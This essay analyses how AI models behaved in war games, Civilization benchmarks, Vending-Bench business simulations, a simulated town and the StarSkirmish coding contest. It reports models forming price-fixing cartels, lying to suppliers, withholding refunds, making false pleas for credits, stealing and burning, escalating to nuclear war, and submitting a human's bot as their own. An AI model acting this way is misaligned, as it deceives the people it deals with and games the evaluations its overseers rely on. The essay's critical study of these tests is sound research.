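A task with a clear finish and time to spare can distinguish effort from ambition, because a player that is merely diligent will stop at the finish. Organisers could isolate dominance-seeking by giving a fixed prize to every player that reaches some threshold, then keeping the game running to see what the players do to one another once their prizes are safe. Aggression is easiest to measure when a peaceful route and a violent one lead to the same prize with about the same chance of success. Most war games meet none of these conditions, because they tell players to win, require them to overpower someone to do it, and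 stop as soon as someone wins.

### Payne's nuclear crises

A good example is the nuclear simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the source of the labels "calculating hawk", "Jekyll and Hyde" and "madman". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, with one model leading each side. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

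Every turn has three steps. A model first assesses the situation, how far it can trust its rival, and how good its own judgment is. It then forecasts the rival's next action and states its confidence. Finally, it chooses a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which may not match the signal, and explains how the action fits its forecast. Both sides decide at the same time, so neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over.

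The actions form a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models receive only verbal descriptions, but the software gives each rung a number. Standing down is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, the first tactical nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850 and all-out nuclear war is 1000.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
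|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached 850 or higher | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| All-out nuclear war by choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-out nuclear war by accident | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(The counts for 450 and 850 are calculated from percentages. They are out of 14 because a model fills both seats when it plays its own copy.)

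The most widely repeated result is that 95% of the games involved nuclear weapons, but accounts differ on whether the models used them or threatened to. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that at least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats. Both versions have a basis in the paper, where both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and 20 of the 21 reached rung 450 or higher. The second count may slightly overstate nuclear use, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, and three times a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

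### Choices and accidents

The simulation also escalated some actions at random. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the software would move the action up the ladder by one to three rungs. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The player learned that the escalation was an accident, but its rival saw only the result.

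There were 46 accidental escalations, in 18 of the 21 games (86%). Jacobs misread that percentage as the share of games in which the models chose actions more extreme than their own reasoning called for. The models chose the nuclear-level actions that made these escalations possible, but not the escalations themselves. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested they consider doing so.

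Of the three all-out nuclear wars, only Gemini's was deliberate. The other two happened when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. The campaign is three rungs below all-out war, so only the largest possible accident could have caused one, but the final warning is one rung below, so any accident would have been enough. By choosing the final warning, GPT-5.2 ran a risk of between 5% and 15% of destroying its rival's cities, which is reckless even if it didn't want that outcome.

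Payne presents the second of these games as a trap in which GPT-5.2, which had often threatened more than it did, used this reputation to surprise Gemini on turn 19. The record lists its signal on that turn as 725 and its action as 1000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signaled, and the accident raised the action to 1000. In both games, Gemini lost on the turn when the accident happened. If both had gone the other way, GPT-5.2 would have won four games and lost four under a deadline, which is much less of a transformation.

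Claude's clean record at the top of the ladder also owes something to luck. Payne counts ten instances in which it reached 850. An accident of two or three rungs from there leads to all-out war. If the three sizes of accident are equally likely, each choice of 850 carries a risk of between 3.3% and 10%. Over ten such choices, the chance of at least one accidental all-out war is

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰ ≈ 29% to 1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

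So a model with the same habits could easily have ended up in an all-out war. The better evidence of a limit is that Claude never chose all-out war, and once explained that the threat to cities showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons".

The same problem affects the lower thresholds, because Payne separates choice from accident only for all-out war, and an accident can also turn a nuclear test into a tactical strike. Accidents affected only about 7% of moves, so they can't account for most of the nuclear use. But each model appeared 14 times, so reclassifying one or two appearances would be enough to change the order of Claude and Gemini.

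### What the simulation rewarded

After each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two. A five-point lead ended the game at once, and otherwise the side with more territory won. A side therefore won by escalating further than its rival. The rules discouraged escalation somewhat, since fighting wore down both sides' forces and threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. But neither side could win peacefully, and no outcome allowed both to gain.

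This partly explains why no model ever chose one of the eight concessions. A player that withdraws while its rival advances loses ground and gets nothing back. The explanation is incomplete because the mildest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint, is worth −5, only slightly less than standing down, which is worth 0 and which the models chose 45 times.

The prompts probably account for some of the rest, since most of them warn against weakness or delay. In one scenario, appearing weak would make allies defect. In another, the enemy is about to launch and "success requires decisive nuclear action". A third mentions the nuclear taboo, then says that when a nation faces annihilation "all options must be considered". Payne notes that the models were also reminded how devastating nuclear war would be, but a reminder does little to offset a prompt that equates hesitation with destruction.

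The prompts also gave the leaders personalities. The profile of one leader, Premier Beta, lists five traits (unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic and ambitious) and describes his way of deciding as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini's supposed madman strategy draws heavily on this profile. In one of the reflections that Payne quotes as evidence for it, Gemini refers to its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase copied from its briefing. Another quotation attributed to Gemini, about how an unpredictable reputation would keep the enemy guessing, comes, according to its footnote, from a game between two copies of Claude, where Claude used the same lines when playing the same leader.

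Payne answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. He also points out that the same prompts led to very different games, which is a strong argument. In the scenario about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the scenario with the imminent enemy launch, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4. Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps, opened by standing down, and eventually won. The prompts pushed every model towards conflict, but some escalated much more readily than others.

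### Hawks, doves and unstated goals

The models also differed in what they were trying to achieve. Payne acknowledges that the code never states the leaders' ultimate objective, and he assumes it is the security of the state, with territory as a rough measure. In its game against its own copy, GPT-5.2 wrote down a different objective, which was to preserve the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". By that standard, 40 turns with a small loss of territory and no nuclear strike was a success. Its four losses without a deadline may therefore reflect different priorities rather than poor play.

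When the prompt stated what counted as winning, GPT-5.2 acted on it. One of the deadline scenarios awards an entire mining concession to the side with more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, repeated the rule in its reasoning, launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Across all games, its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, while those of Claude and Gemini hardly changed. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause. GPT-5.2 seems to have been pursuing an assigned goal, with a worrying willingness to use violence, and nothing here suggests that it wanted power over its rival for its own sake.

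Claude is a better candidate for dominance-seeking. In the games without a deadline, all six of its wins over other models were knockouts, though it could have settled for a modest lead and held it until turn 40. It also exceeded its public signals when the stakes were high. At low levels, its action matched its signal 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions in the middle range and 60% of those at the top were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne reads this as a plan to build trust and then exploit it.

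That pattern is less revealing than it looks, because Payne sorted the turns by how extreme the action was. Even if a player's signals and actions differed only at random, its most violent actions would mostly exceed its signals, and its mildest would mostly match or fall short of them. Sorting the turns by signal would be a fairer test. At least once, Claude did mean to exploit a rival that expected restraint, writing that a "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". But it did so to win a game in which only territory counted.

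The knockouts are also ambiguous. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, so knocking out an opponent was the only way to be safe from a comeback. In one game where Claude was well ahead, it chose to continue with conventional forces and avoid the risks of nuclear signalling. A player that wanted control above all else would have had little reason to hold back. When Claude did escalate sharply, it sometimes justified this by citing the prompt's statement that "this opportunity may not come again".

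So the label "hawk" seems to fairly describe Claude Sonnet 4's methods. Under the same instructions, it was more willing than GPT-5.2 to threaten and attack, at least when there was no deadline. The games can't show whether it would have done so if there had been another way to win.

### Civilization V: choosing how to win

Civilization lets players choose whether to pursue conquest, which is only one of several ways to win. They found cities, develop technologies and deal with their neighbours over hundreds of turns. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) used Civilization V, where a player can win by conquering its rivals, winning the space race, spreading its culture or collecting enough votes in a world congress. It tested seven models in 307 games, each with eight players.

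A model picks which of the four victories to aim for, chooses technologies and policies, and sets 34 priorities, such as how much weight to give attack, expansion or the use of nuclear weapons. The game's own AI then moves the units and handles the other tactics. Because a model can aim for conquest without knowing how to manoeuvre an army, its choice of victory is unusually easy to interpret.

Since each game has only one winner, a list of results would say little about the other seven players. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. It takes 23 measures of each player's position, such as cities, population, technologies, votes and military strength, together with how far the game has progressed. It turns them into a strength u for each player and then into a probability:

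pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u₈))

Eight equally strong players each have a 12.5% chance. If one player has strength 1 and the other seven have strength 0, the stronger player's chance is 2.72/(2.72 + 7), or 28%. To keep the test fair, the researchers estimated the chances in each game with a network that had not trained on that game.

The network ranked a randomly chosen eventual winner above a randomly chosen loser about 87% of the time. The game's own running score did so 83% of the time, but it predicted the winner poorly except when somebody won by conquest. To rate each model, the researchers averaged its chances of winning over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compared the result with that of the strongest player. None of the models was clearly better overall than the game's built-in strategist, so the choices reported here were made by middling players.

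Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing the space race. The share rose to 78% in a second set-up, where a weaker model summarised news about cities, armies and events. Sonnet therefore spent at most 35% of its time on conquest in the first set-up and 22% in the second. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B spent 52% of its time on diplomacy in the second set-up. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 divided most of its time between culture (36% to 42%) and conquest (33%). An even split across the four routes would give conquest 25%, so 33% is only a mild preference.

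These preferences look like real differences between the models. The way a model switched between goals was similar in both set-ups, with an average correlation of 0.76, while the correlation between different models was only 0.07. The summaries did have some influence, as DeepSeek V3.2's share for diplomacy rose from 27% to 47% when it received them. GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the summaries and favours diplomacy itself, so its preference may have influenced the models that read them. That can't fully explain the summaries' effect, because Sonnet favoured science even more after receiving the same kind of summaries.

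Some models did not favor the route they were best at, which suggests that their choices did not simply reflect ability. MiniMax without summaries mostly aimed for culture, but its rating was highest in the games where it mainly pursued diplomacy (the paper gives 1713 in one place and 1660 in another, compared with 1500 for the built-in strategist). Sonnet seemed to pursue science more out of habit than calculation, since it stuck to that route even when another copy of Sonnet in the same game was also pursuing it, which lowered both copies' chances.

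Ratings for each route call for some caution because the players chose their routes after seeing their positions. Kimi-K2.5 with summaries scored 1612 when it mainly pursued conquest, well above its overall rating of 1503, but this comes from only 17 games, and it may have turned to conquest when it already had a strong army. Most changes of goal came when a model's chance of winning was below 12.5%, so a late switch to conquest may also be a sign of desperation.

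The contrast with the nuclear crises is still striking. The Claude model that Payne called a hawk could win only by overpowering its rival. A slightly later Claude model, which had four ways to win, including conquest, mostly tried to build a spaceship. But these are different versions, and a player pursuing a science victory can still bomb its neighbours. Chen and colleagues mention that some models showed a "hyper-focus on nuclear weapons", but don't name the models. The game logs contain the priorities each model set for attack and nuclear use. Comparing these priorities among players with the same victory goal would test aggression much more directly.

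### Civilization VI and the bombing of Toulouse

A separate benchmark, also called CivBench, uses Civilization VI. Liam Wilkinson, the developer behind the nuclear strike on Toulouse, built the first version as a side project and described it in June 2026. The academic paper, *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and reports 23 games in which one model plays against the game's built-in AI. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and, for a single game, Kimi-K2.5.

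The models won only three games, all through science. Three wins are far too few to establish a preference, though they might seem to fit with the Civilization V results. The models won none of the four games on a map where only military victory counted. If they can't conquer when conquest is the only way to win, their failure to conquer elsewhere is weak evidence about their preferences.

In this version, the model controls everything itself through 76 software tools. A human player notices a rival's army or a warning on the screen without trying, but the model sees only the information it requests, so it can miss a rival's progress entirely. The instructions advised checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to victory, but the models did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats, they didn't check at all in the last 20 turns, although the tools would have shown the winner's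 progress.

The models were also poor at carrying out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific commitments from the models' diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the models had acted on them within ten turns. With half marks for partial success, the scores ranged from 48% to 66%. The models may have had good reason to abandon some of these plans. Even so, a diary entry about crushing a neighbour would be weak evidence of what the model was going to do, and a model that never invaded might still have wanted to.

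This helps explain the Toulouse game. In Wilkinson's account, *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, the agent had peacefully built the best trade network on the map and alliances on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory. But it didn't notice the spread of French culture for about a hundred turns. It turned to nuclear weapons only when nothing else had worked, and France still won, though not through culture.

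Destroying the city was plainly aggressive, but it is a poor example of ambition or dominance-seeking. An agent intent on controlling its rivals would presumably have monitored the strongest of them. This one had not done so for a hundred turns, and it attacked only when it was about to lose, in defense of the ordinary goal of winning the game.

It is fair to call the strike a last resort, but the agent was partly responsible for the emergency because it could have checked on France much earlier. It could also have accepted defeat, as a player with a strong enough objection to bombing cities would have done. It is hard to say how much such an objection should count in a game where nuclear weapons are a normal part of the rules and the citizens are numbers. The attack is evidence of what the agent will do to avoid defeat in Civilization, but one strike in one game doesn't show how often it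 would do so.

### When nobody says what winning means

In all of these games, the organisers or the rules set the goal, so none of them is a good test of whether a model gives itself larger goals. The AI Village is a better test because its goals are open-ended. If an agent there took on a project much bigger than its task, it would have chosen that project itself.

Ambition is easy to confuse with distraction. An agent that leaves a task to start something else may have a larger aim, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. The models dropped many of their own plans in Civilization VI, so losing track is often the more likely explanation. Choosing what to post about was part of the job for the agents that Arcada Labs ran on X, so settling on favourite subjects wasn't a sign of ambition either. A real sign of ambition would be an agent that kept returning to a goal nobody had given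 it, and gave up progress on its assigned task to pursue that goal.

Loose goals also show what agents do when they could compete but choose not to. An agent that is told to beat the others but shares its work with them is probably not seeking dominance. But it may just be helping whoever asks in the chat room, without thinking much about the contest, because developers train these models to be helpful assistants. To distinguish these explanations, the organisers could tell the agent what it would lose by helping and see whether it still helps.

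### How much is dominance-seeking?

Very little of the behaviour in these contests needs to be explained by a desire for control. Payne's models escalated in a game that rewarded escalation, and they had been warned in their prompts against weakness. In Civilization V, where conquest was optional, the clearest preference was for the space race. The agent that bombed Toulouse was trying to stop another player from winning. The experiments do support the conclusion that models with the same instructions differ in how much violence they will use to carry them out, and that for GPT-5.2 the amount depended heavily on the situation.

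These games usually stop at the point where dominance-seeking would become visible, so the lack of clear evidence for it is not strong evidence against it. Payne's published records might allow a partial test. A player that escalates only to win should ease off once it has a comfortable lead, while one that seeks control should keep escalating. Claude held back in at least one game when it was ahead, but a proper comparison would cover every turn when a model was ahead and exclude the accidents.

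## Restraint when breaking the rules pays

A player shows restraint when it passes up an advantage because taking it would break a rule or harm somebody. The test is whether it still does so when nobody enforces the rule. Suppose cheating gains a player g dollars, and the organisers catch cheats with probability q and fine them F dollars. A player that cares only about money will cheat whenever g is greater than qF. If cheating gains $100 and the fine is $1,000, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter such a player. Without enforcement q is zero, so it will cheat for any gain, and a player that still declines is giving up money.

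Restraint differs from cooperativeness, although the two are easy to confuse because both can mean passing up points. If three shopkeepers agree to keep their prices high, each cooperates with the other two by not undercutting them, but their customers pay more and the agreement is usually illegal. A very cooperative model could join such a cartel and keep to the agreement, while a restrained one would refuse to join and be counted as a defector if the cooperation rate were calculated only among the shopkeepers.

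Restraint also requires the model to have noticed the advantage and known that it was forbidden, so a model that never thinks of price-fixing has not shown restraint by avoiding it.

### The vending machine cartel

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, includes such temptations in a simulated vending machine business. A model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, haggling, setting prices and answering customers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, and the model is scored only on its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers among the hazards.

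In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July 2026 round. Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others. The models knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could report misconduct to a management address, but management never stepped in.

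All three models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). If customers bought 300 bottles a week and always chose the cheapest machine, keeping the agreement would earn each model 100 × $0.65 = $65 a week, while undercutting it by a cent would earn Sol 300 × $0.64 = $192. The simulated customers probably care less about a one-cent difference, so the true gain would have been smaller.

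Sol showed no restraint when it proposed the price floor. Its later price cut is harder to judge. The cut broke Sol's promise to the other two, but it also made drinks slightly cheaper, and competition law is partly meant to encourage companies to break such agreements.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 identified price-fixing in its reasoning as a breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, so ignorance of the law does not explain its conduct. Opus 5 also made up rival bids when it negotiated with suppliers. It broke 11 truces with its competitors, while the other two models broke three between them. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54, or about $1.42 per simulated year, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

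The truce count is hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. Breaking a truce on prices may also help the customers, as Sol's price cut did. The refunds are a better measure of restraint, because the customers never joined the contest and the model was keeping money it owed them.

Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic credits Opus 5 with a record $11,182 in competitive play, but TechFeed gives that figure as the model's average over five solo runs. TechFeed also cites a headline about Opus 5 colluding "to win", although it came second in this round. Five days before that article appeared, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, especially if Anthropic mostly tested situations in which lying would not have helped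 the model.

The instruction to out-earn the others partly explains this, since a model that refunds customers is neglecting its assignment if the instruction is read narrowly. But few people would take an order to beat the competition as permission to commit fraud, and other models with similar assignments have played much more honestly.

### Earlier Claude models on the same benchmark

Claude's conduct on this benchmark has changed back and forth between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, reasoning privately that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains", as quoted in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026.

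Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut, according to the website Claude World. It had actually ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented competitors' quotes and, in the Arena, recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Its failure to pay refunds appears to have been deliberate, because its end-of-year reflection listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Its final balance was $8,017.

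Opus 4.7 also lied to suppliers and denied refunds, and it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was citing Andon Labs and had an obvious interest in the comparison. If a model can win this game honestly, the task alone does not explain the cheating.

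Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. It turned down one price deal as "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes reasoned about what punishments the designers might have built into the simulation. The post concludes that fear of consequences kept it honest more than ethics did. That inference is reasonable, though only the first of the two reasons in the quote is about risk. In terms of the inequality above, Opus 4.8 seems to have guessed that q was greater than zero, so it might behave worse once it learned that nobody would intervene.

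The old behaviour returned less than two weeks later with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when the model competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only one to initiate price collusion. In the lab's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs (95% Wilson interval 47% to 91%), so the behaviour is common, though its exact frequency is uncertain.

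In one case, Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, "locking him into a dependent relationship". Andon Labs calls this power-seeking. The plan looks more like dominance-seeking than most of what happened in the war games, but controlling a rival's prices would also have raised Fable's profits, so Fable may not have wanted control for its own sake.

In Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy, a slightly later version, Fable 5.1, accepted its own shutdown to keep other models running. This generosity is compatible with forming cartels, because a cartel also benefits the other models. It does so at the expense of customers, and the simulated economy had no customers.

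### Crime in a simulated town

In Vending-Bench, models can misbehave only in the ways that running a small business allows. *Emergence World* (2026) put models in a town, where they could misbehave in more ways. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, built five copies of the town, put ten agents in each and ran them for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one town, and the fifth town had a mixture of the four models.

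The agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, publishing, proposing laws and voting. They die if their energy runs out, and they need credits to recharge it. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant, or steal up to ten from a nearby agent.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town | Survivors, own town | Confirmed false claims to be out of credits, own town |
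|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Fortune (2026) described Claude's town as a largely stable democracy with zero crime, and said Grok's ended in 183 crimes and extinction within four days. The crimes don't by themselves explain the extinction. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill directly. Gemini's agents broke the rules at a slightly higher rate than Grok's, and all ten were alive at the end.

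A "crime" in this study is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Threats do not count, although the figures for the mixed town seem to include at least one. Only theft tests restraint directly, because the other two crimes earn no credits. Arson earns no energy either. A punch can restore an agent's "influence", one of the needs that the simulation tracks, but according to the prompt, so can a hug. Of the 237 crimes in the mixed town, 24 were thefts, 55 were arson and 158 were violence. Most of them are therefore better evidence of aggression, or of enthusiastic role-play, than of a failure to resist temptation.

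The prompts encouraged role-play. The arson tool came with advice to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's instructions included using physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can". Each agent's prompt also named the model that powered it, which might have led a model to act out its reputation. But every town had the same roles, so instructions alone can't explain the differences between towns. Claude's agents never threw a punch, and the agent called Kade, whose job was to take risks, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions in Grok's town and none in Claude's.

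Enforcement was weak, but victims and bystanders could see who had committed a robbery, file a complaint and propose a punishment. Some of the good behaviour in Claude's town may therefore have come from caution about being punished, especially since its agents voted often, casting 332 votes on 58 proposals.

GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but Gizmodo reports that all ten died within a week because they failed to take actions needed for survival. Their low crime count is weak evidence of virtue. An agent that starves rather than steal a neighbour's credits might be showing great restraint, but these agents also neglected the legal ways of staying alive and never voted. They would probably have left the credits alone even if theft had been legal.

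### The lies in Claude's town

Claude's agents did take one kind of dishonest advantage. They told others they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the simulation's records show they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in Claude's town, the most in any of the five towns.

Those messages came from only a handful of episodes, since one false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five messages. Claude's agents also had more time to lie than Grok's. Claude's ten agents ran for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so their 18 messages come to about 0.12 per agent-day. Grok's town lasted at most about 40 agent-days, so its four messages come to at least 0.10. On this evidence, Claude's agents were about as dishonest as Grok's, though far more peaceful.

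It is unclear whether the false pleas broke a rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception as a prohibited act, but elsewhere they classify it as breaking no explicit rule, and the five articles of the town's original constitution do not mention it. Either way, the pleas were a failure of restraint, because they took credits from others by deceit. A short test would have missed them, since the classifier that searched for violations flagged nothing in Claude's town during the first nine days.

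Claude's only recorded crimes happened in the mixed town, where one of the two Claude agents was again Kade. By day 10, a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade threatened Flora, then stole from it twice. The two Claude agents committed no other offences in their 8,168 actions.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them. Retaliation is a simpler explanation. Kade did not start robbing bystanders, and nobody in Claude's own town ever burned its home, so the same disposition could have been present in both towns and had a reason to show itself in only one. All three acts also belong to a single quarrel, which makes them closer to one observation than to three. (The wider influence of other agents comes up again in the discussion of how far traits hold across opponents.)

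### What one town per model can establish

Each row of the table is based on one town, so it shows that such a society can happen but not how often. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcome was always the same, which helps. If Grok's towns collapsed only half the time, three runs would all collapse one time in eight. But they publish figures for only one "representative" run of each set-up and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

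The models are also unevenly matched. The paper presents them as comparable in cost, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model, while Flash and mini are small models, and Grok ran without extended reasoning. A stronger model may find it easier to survive legally and so have less reason to steal.

Emergence AI also has a stake in the interpretation. Akkil and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, and that developers should add gates, which are software checks that block any forbidden action the model attempts. Their own platform has a weak form of these gates. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment does not test it, because no town blocked the criminal tools. A sixth town with stronger gates would have shown what they prevent and whether agents get around them.

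### Copying the champion in StarSkirmish

In both of these simulations, the crimes are part of the fiction. In the StarSkirmish case of autumn 2026, the rule at issue belonged to the contest itself. For *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) gave ten language models an hour each to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first among the models, but both finished behind Stardust, the best bot written by a human programmer.

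According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, on 2 October the two models were competing in a longer version with no time limit, improving their bots and climbing through five tiers of opponents. Astra's bot was losing when Astra downloaded a copy of Stardust and ran that instead. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Astra's own bot then beat several strong opponents. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that McPheeters asked that Sunday whether Astra could avoid a score of 0–1000, and answered two hours later that it could not.

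Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* points out that any wins with Stardust would really have belonged to Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen, who wrote it in 2020. But Astra may not have broken a stated rule. According to McPheeters' description of the benchmark, each model writes a bot. The description doesn't ban borrowing code, and the models could read three demonstration bots. Programmers often reuse one another's code, but entering a rival's complete program as one's own plainly defeats the purpose of the test. A model as capable as Astra could probably have worked that out, though a written ban would have removed the doubt.

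McPheeters and Rod Breslau, a journalist who was watching, said Astra got frustrated. Playtech objects that there is no evidence of frustration, only of a model finding an effective strategy that the organiser had not intended. Losing could affect a model's choices without frustrating it, since a model that is already winning gains little from a better bot.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a 15 October version in which the models have no internet access. Astra came first but won only 7% of its games against the three best human-written bots, which suggests how much a copy of Stardust would help. Cutting off the internet protects the scores but also removes the temptation to cheat. To measure restraint, the organiser would have to state the ban, leave the internet on, and run Astra and Opus 5.5 many times each from both winning and losing positions. The October incident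 is a single case, so it can't show how often Astra breaks the rules or how it compares with Claude.

### Games without victims

A defender of these models can reply that nobody was hurt, because the customers who never got their refunds and the libraries that burned were simulated. People who rob banks in video games are not usually dishonest in real life, and a model that recognises a simulation may likewise treat its laws as part of a game. The Opus 4.8 post partly supports this reply, noting that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think real people are affected.

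Awareness of the simulation probably explains some of the behaviour, but it doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5 also ran imaginary vending machines, and they played honestly. To defend the explanation, one would have to show that the honest models were less aware of the simulation, or that they hold to their principles even in games. The explanation also fits StarSkirmish poorly, because Astra copied a real person's program in a real competition, although the harm was slight.

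An experiment could settle the question by varying only whether real people could lose money. Opus 5 could run one machine with simulated customers and another with paying ones, with the same complaints and the same instruction to maximise profit. If it refunded only the real customers, the defenders would be right, but if it refunded neither group, the simulation would not excuse its behaviour. The model would have to believe that only one group was real, and testing whether models know they are in a simulation is a separate problem. Andon Labs could also have management answer reports of misconduct in half of the runs, to see how much of the good behaviour is an attempt to avoid punishment.

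Even if the reply is correct, it is reassuring only if models can reliably tell a simulation from reality, because an agent that mistook a real shop for a test would withhold refunds from real customers.

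## Telling disposition from ability, instructions and role-play

A model that withholds a simulated customer's refund may be dishonest, or it may know that the customer does not exist. Most of the behaviour in these contests has rival explanations like this one. Suppose a model attacks its ally in Diplomacy. To conclude that it is disposed to betray, an observer needs four premises:

1. The model had the ability to avoid the attack. It understood whom it was attacking and could have written a different order.
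2. The prompt did not ask for the attack.
3. The model was not merely acting the part of a ruthless general.
4. The model did not behave specially because it saw that it was in a test.

Any of these four premises can fail while the others hold. If someone is 80% sure of each, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 41% sure (0.8⁴) that all four are true.

### Could the model have acted otherwise?

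Weak players can look peaceful because they cannot organise an invasion, just as the agents that starved in GPT-5-mini's town looked law-abiding. They can also look stubborn if they repeat their earlier orders. Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns of Diplomacy with the small model Devstral-Small in every seat, and noticed that past orders influenced new ones. When they left the record of past orders out of the prompt, more of the model's orders succeeded. A long run of passive turns may therefore be one early choice that the model keeps copying.

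Strong players raise a harder problem, because a model that could win more easily by betraying its allies may be holding back. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbours, described earlier, made it reluctant to take their territory. To test this, they reran the benchmark for o3 and Kimi-K2 without negotiation, so that neither model had promises to keep.

Each supply centre is worth a point in the benchmark's score. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with negotiation (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 points without it (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a lead at least that large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. Duffy and colleagues take the results to mean that o3 plays much better when its agreements do not constrain it. If they are right, o3 was losing points by staying loyal, which would be far better evidence of a value than friendly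 messages are.

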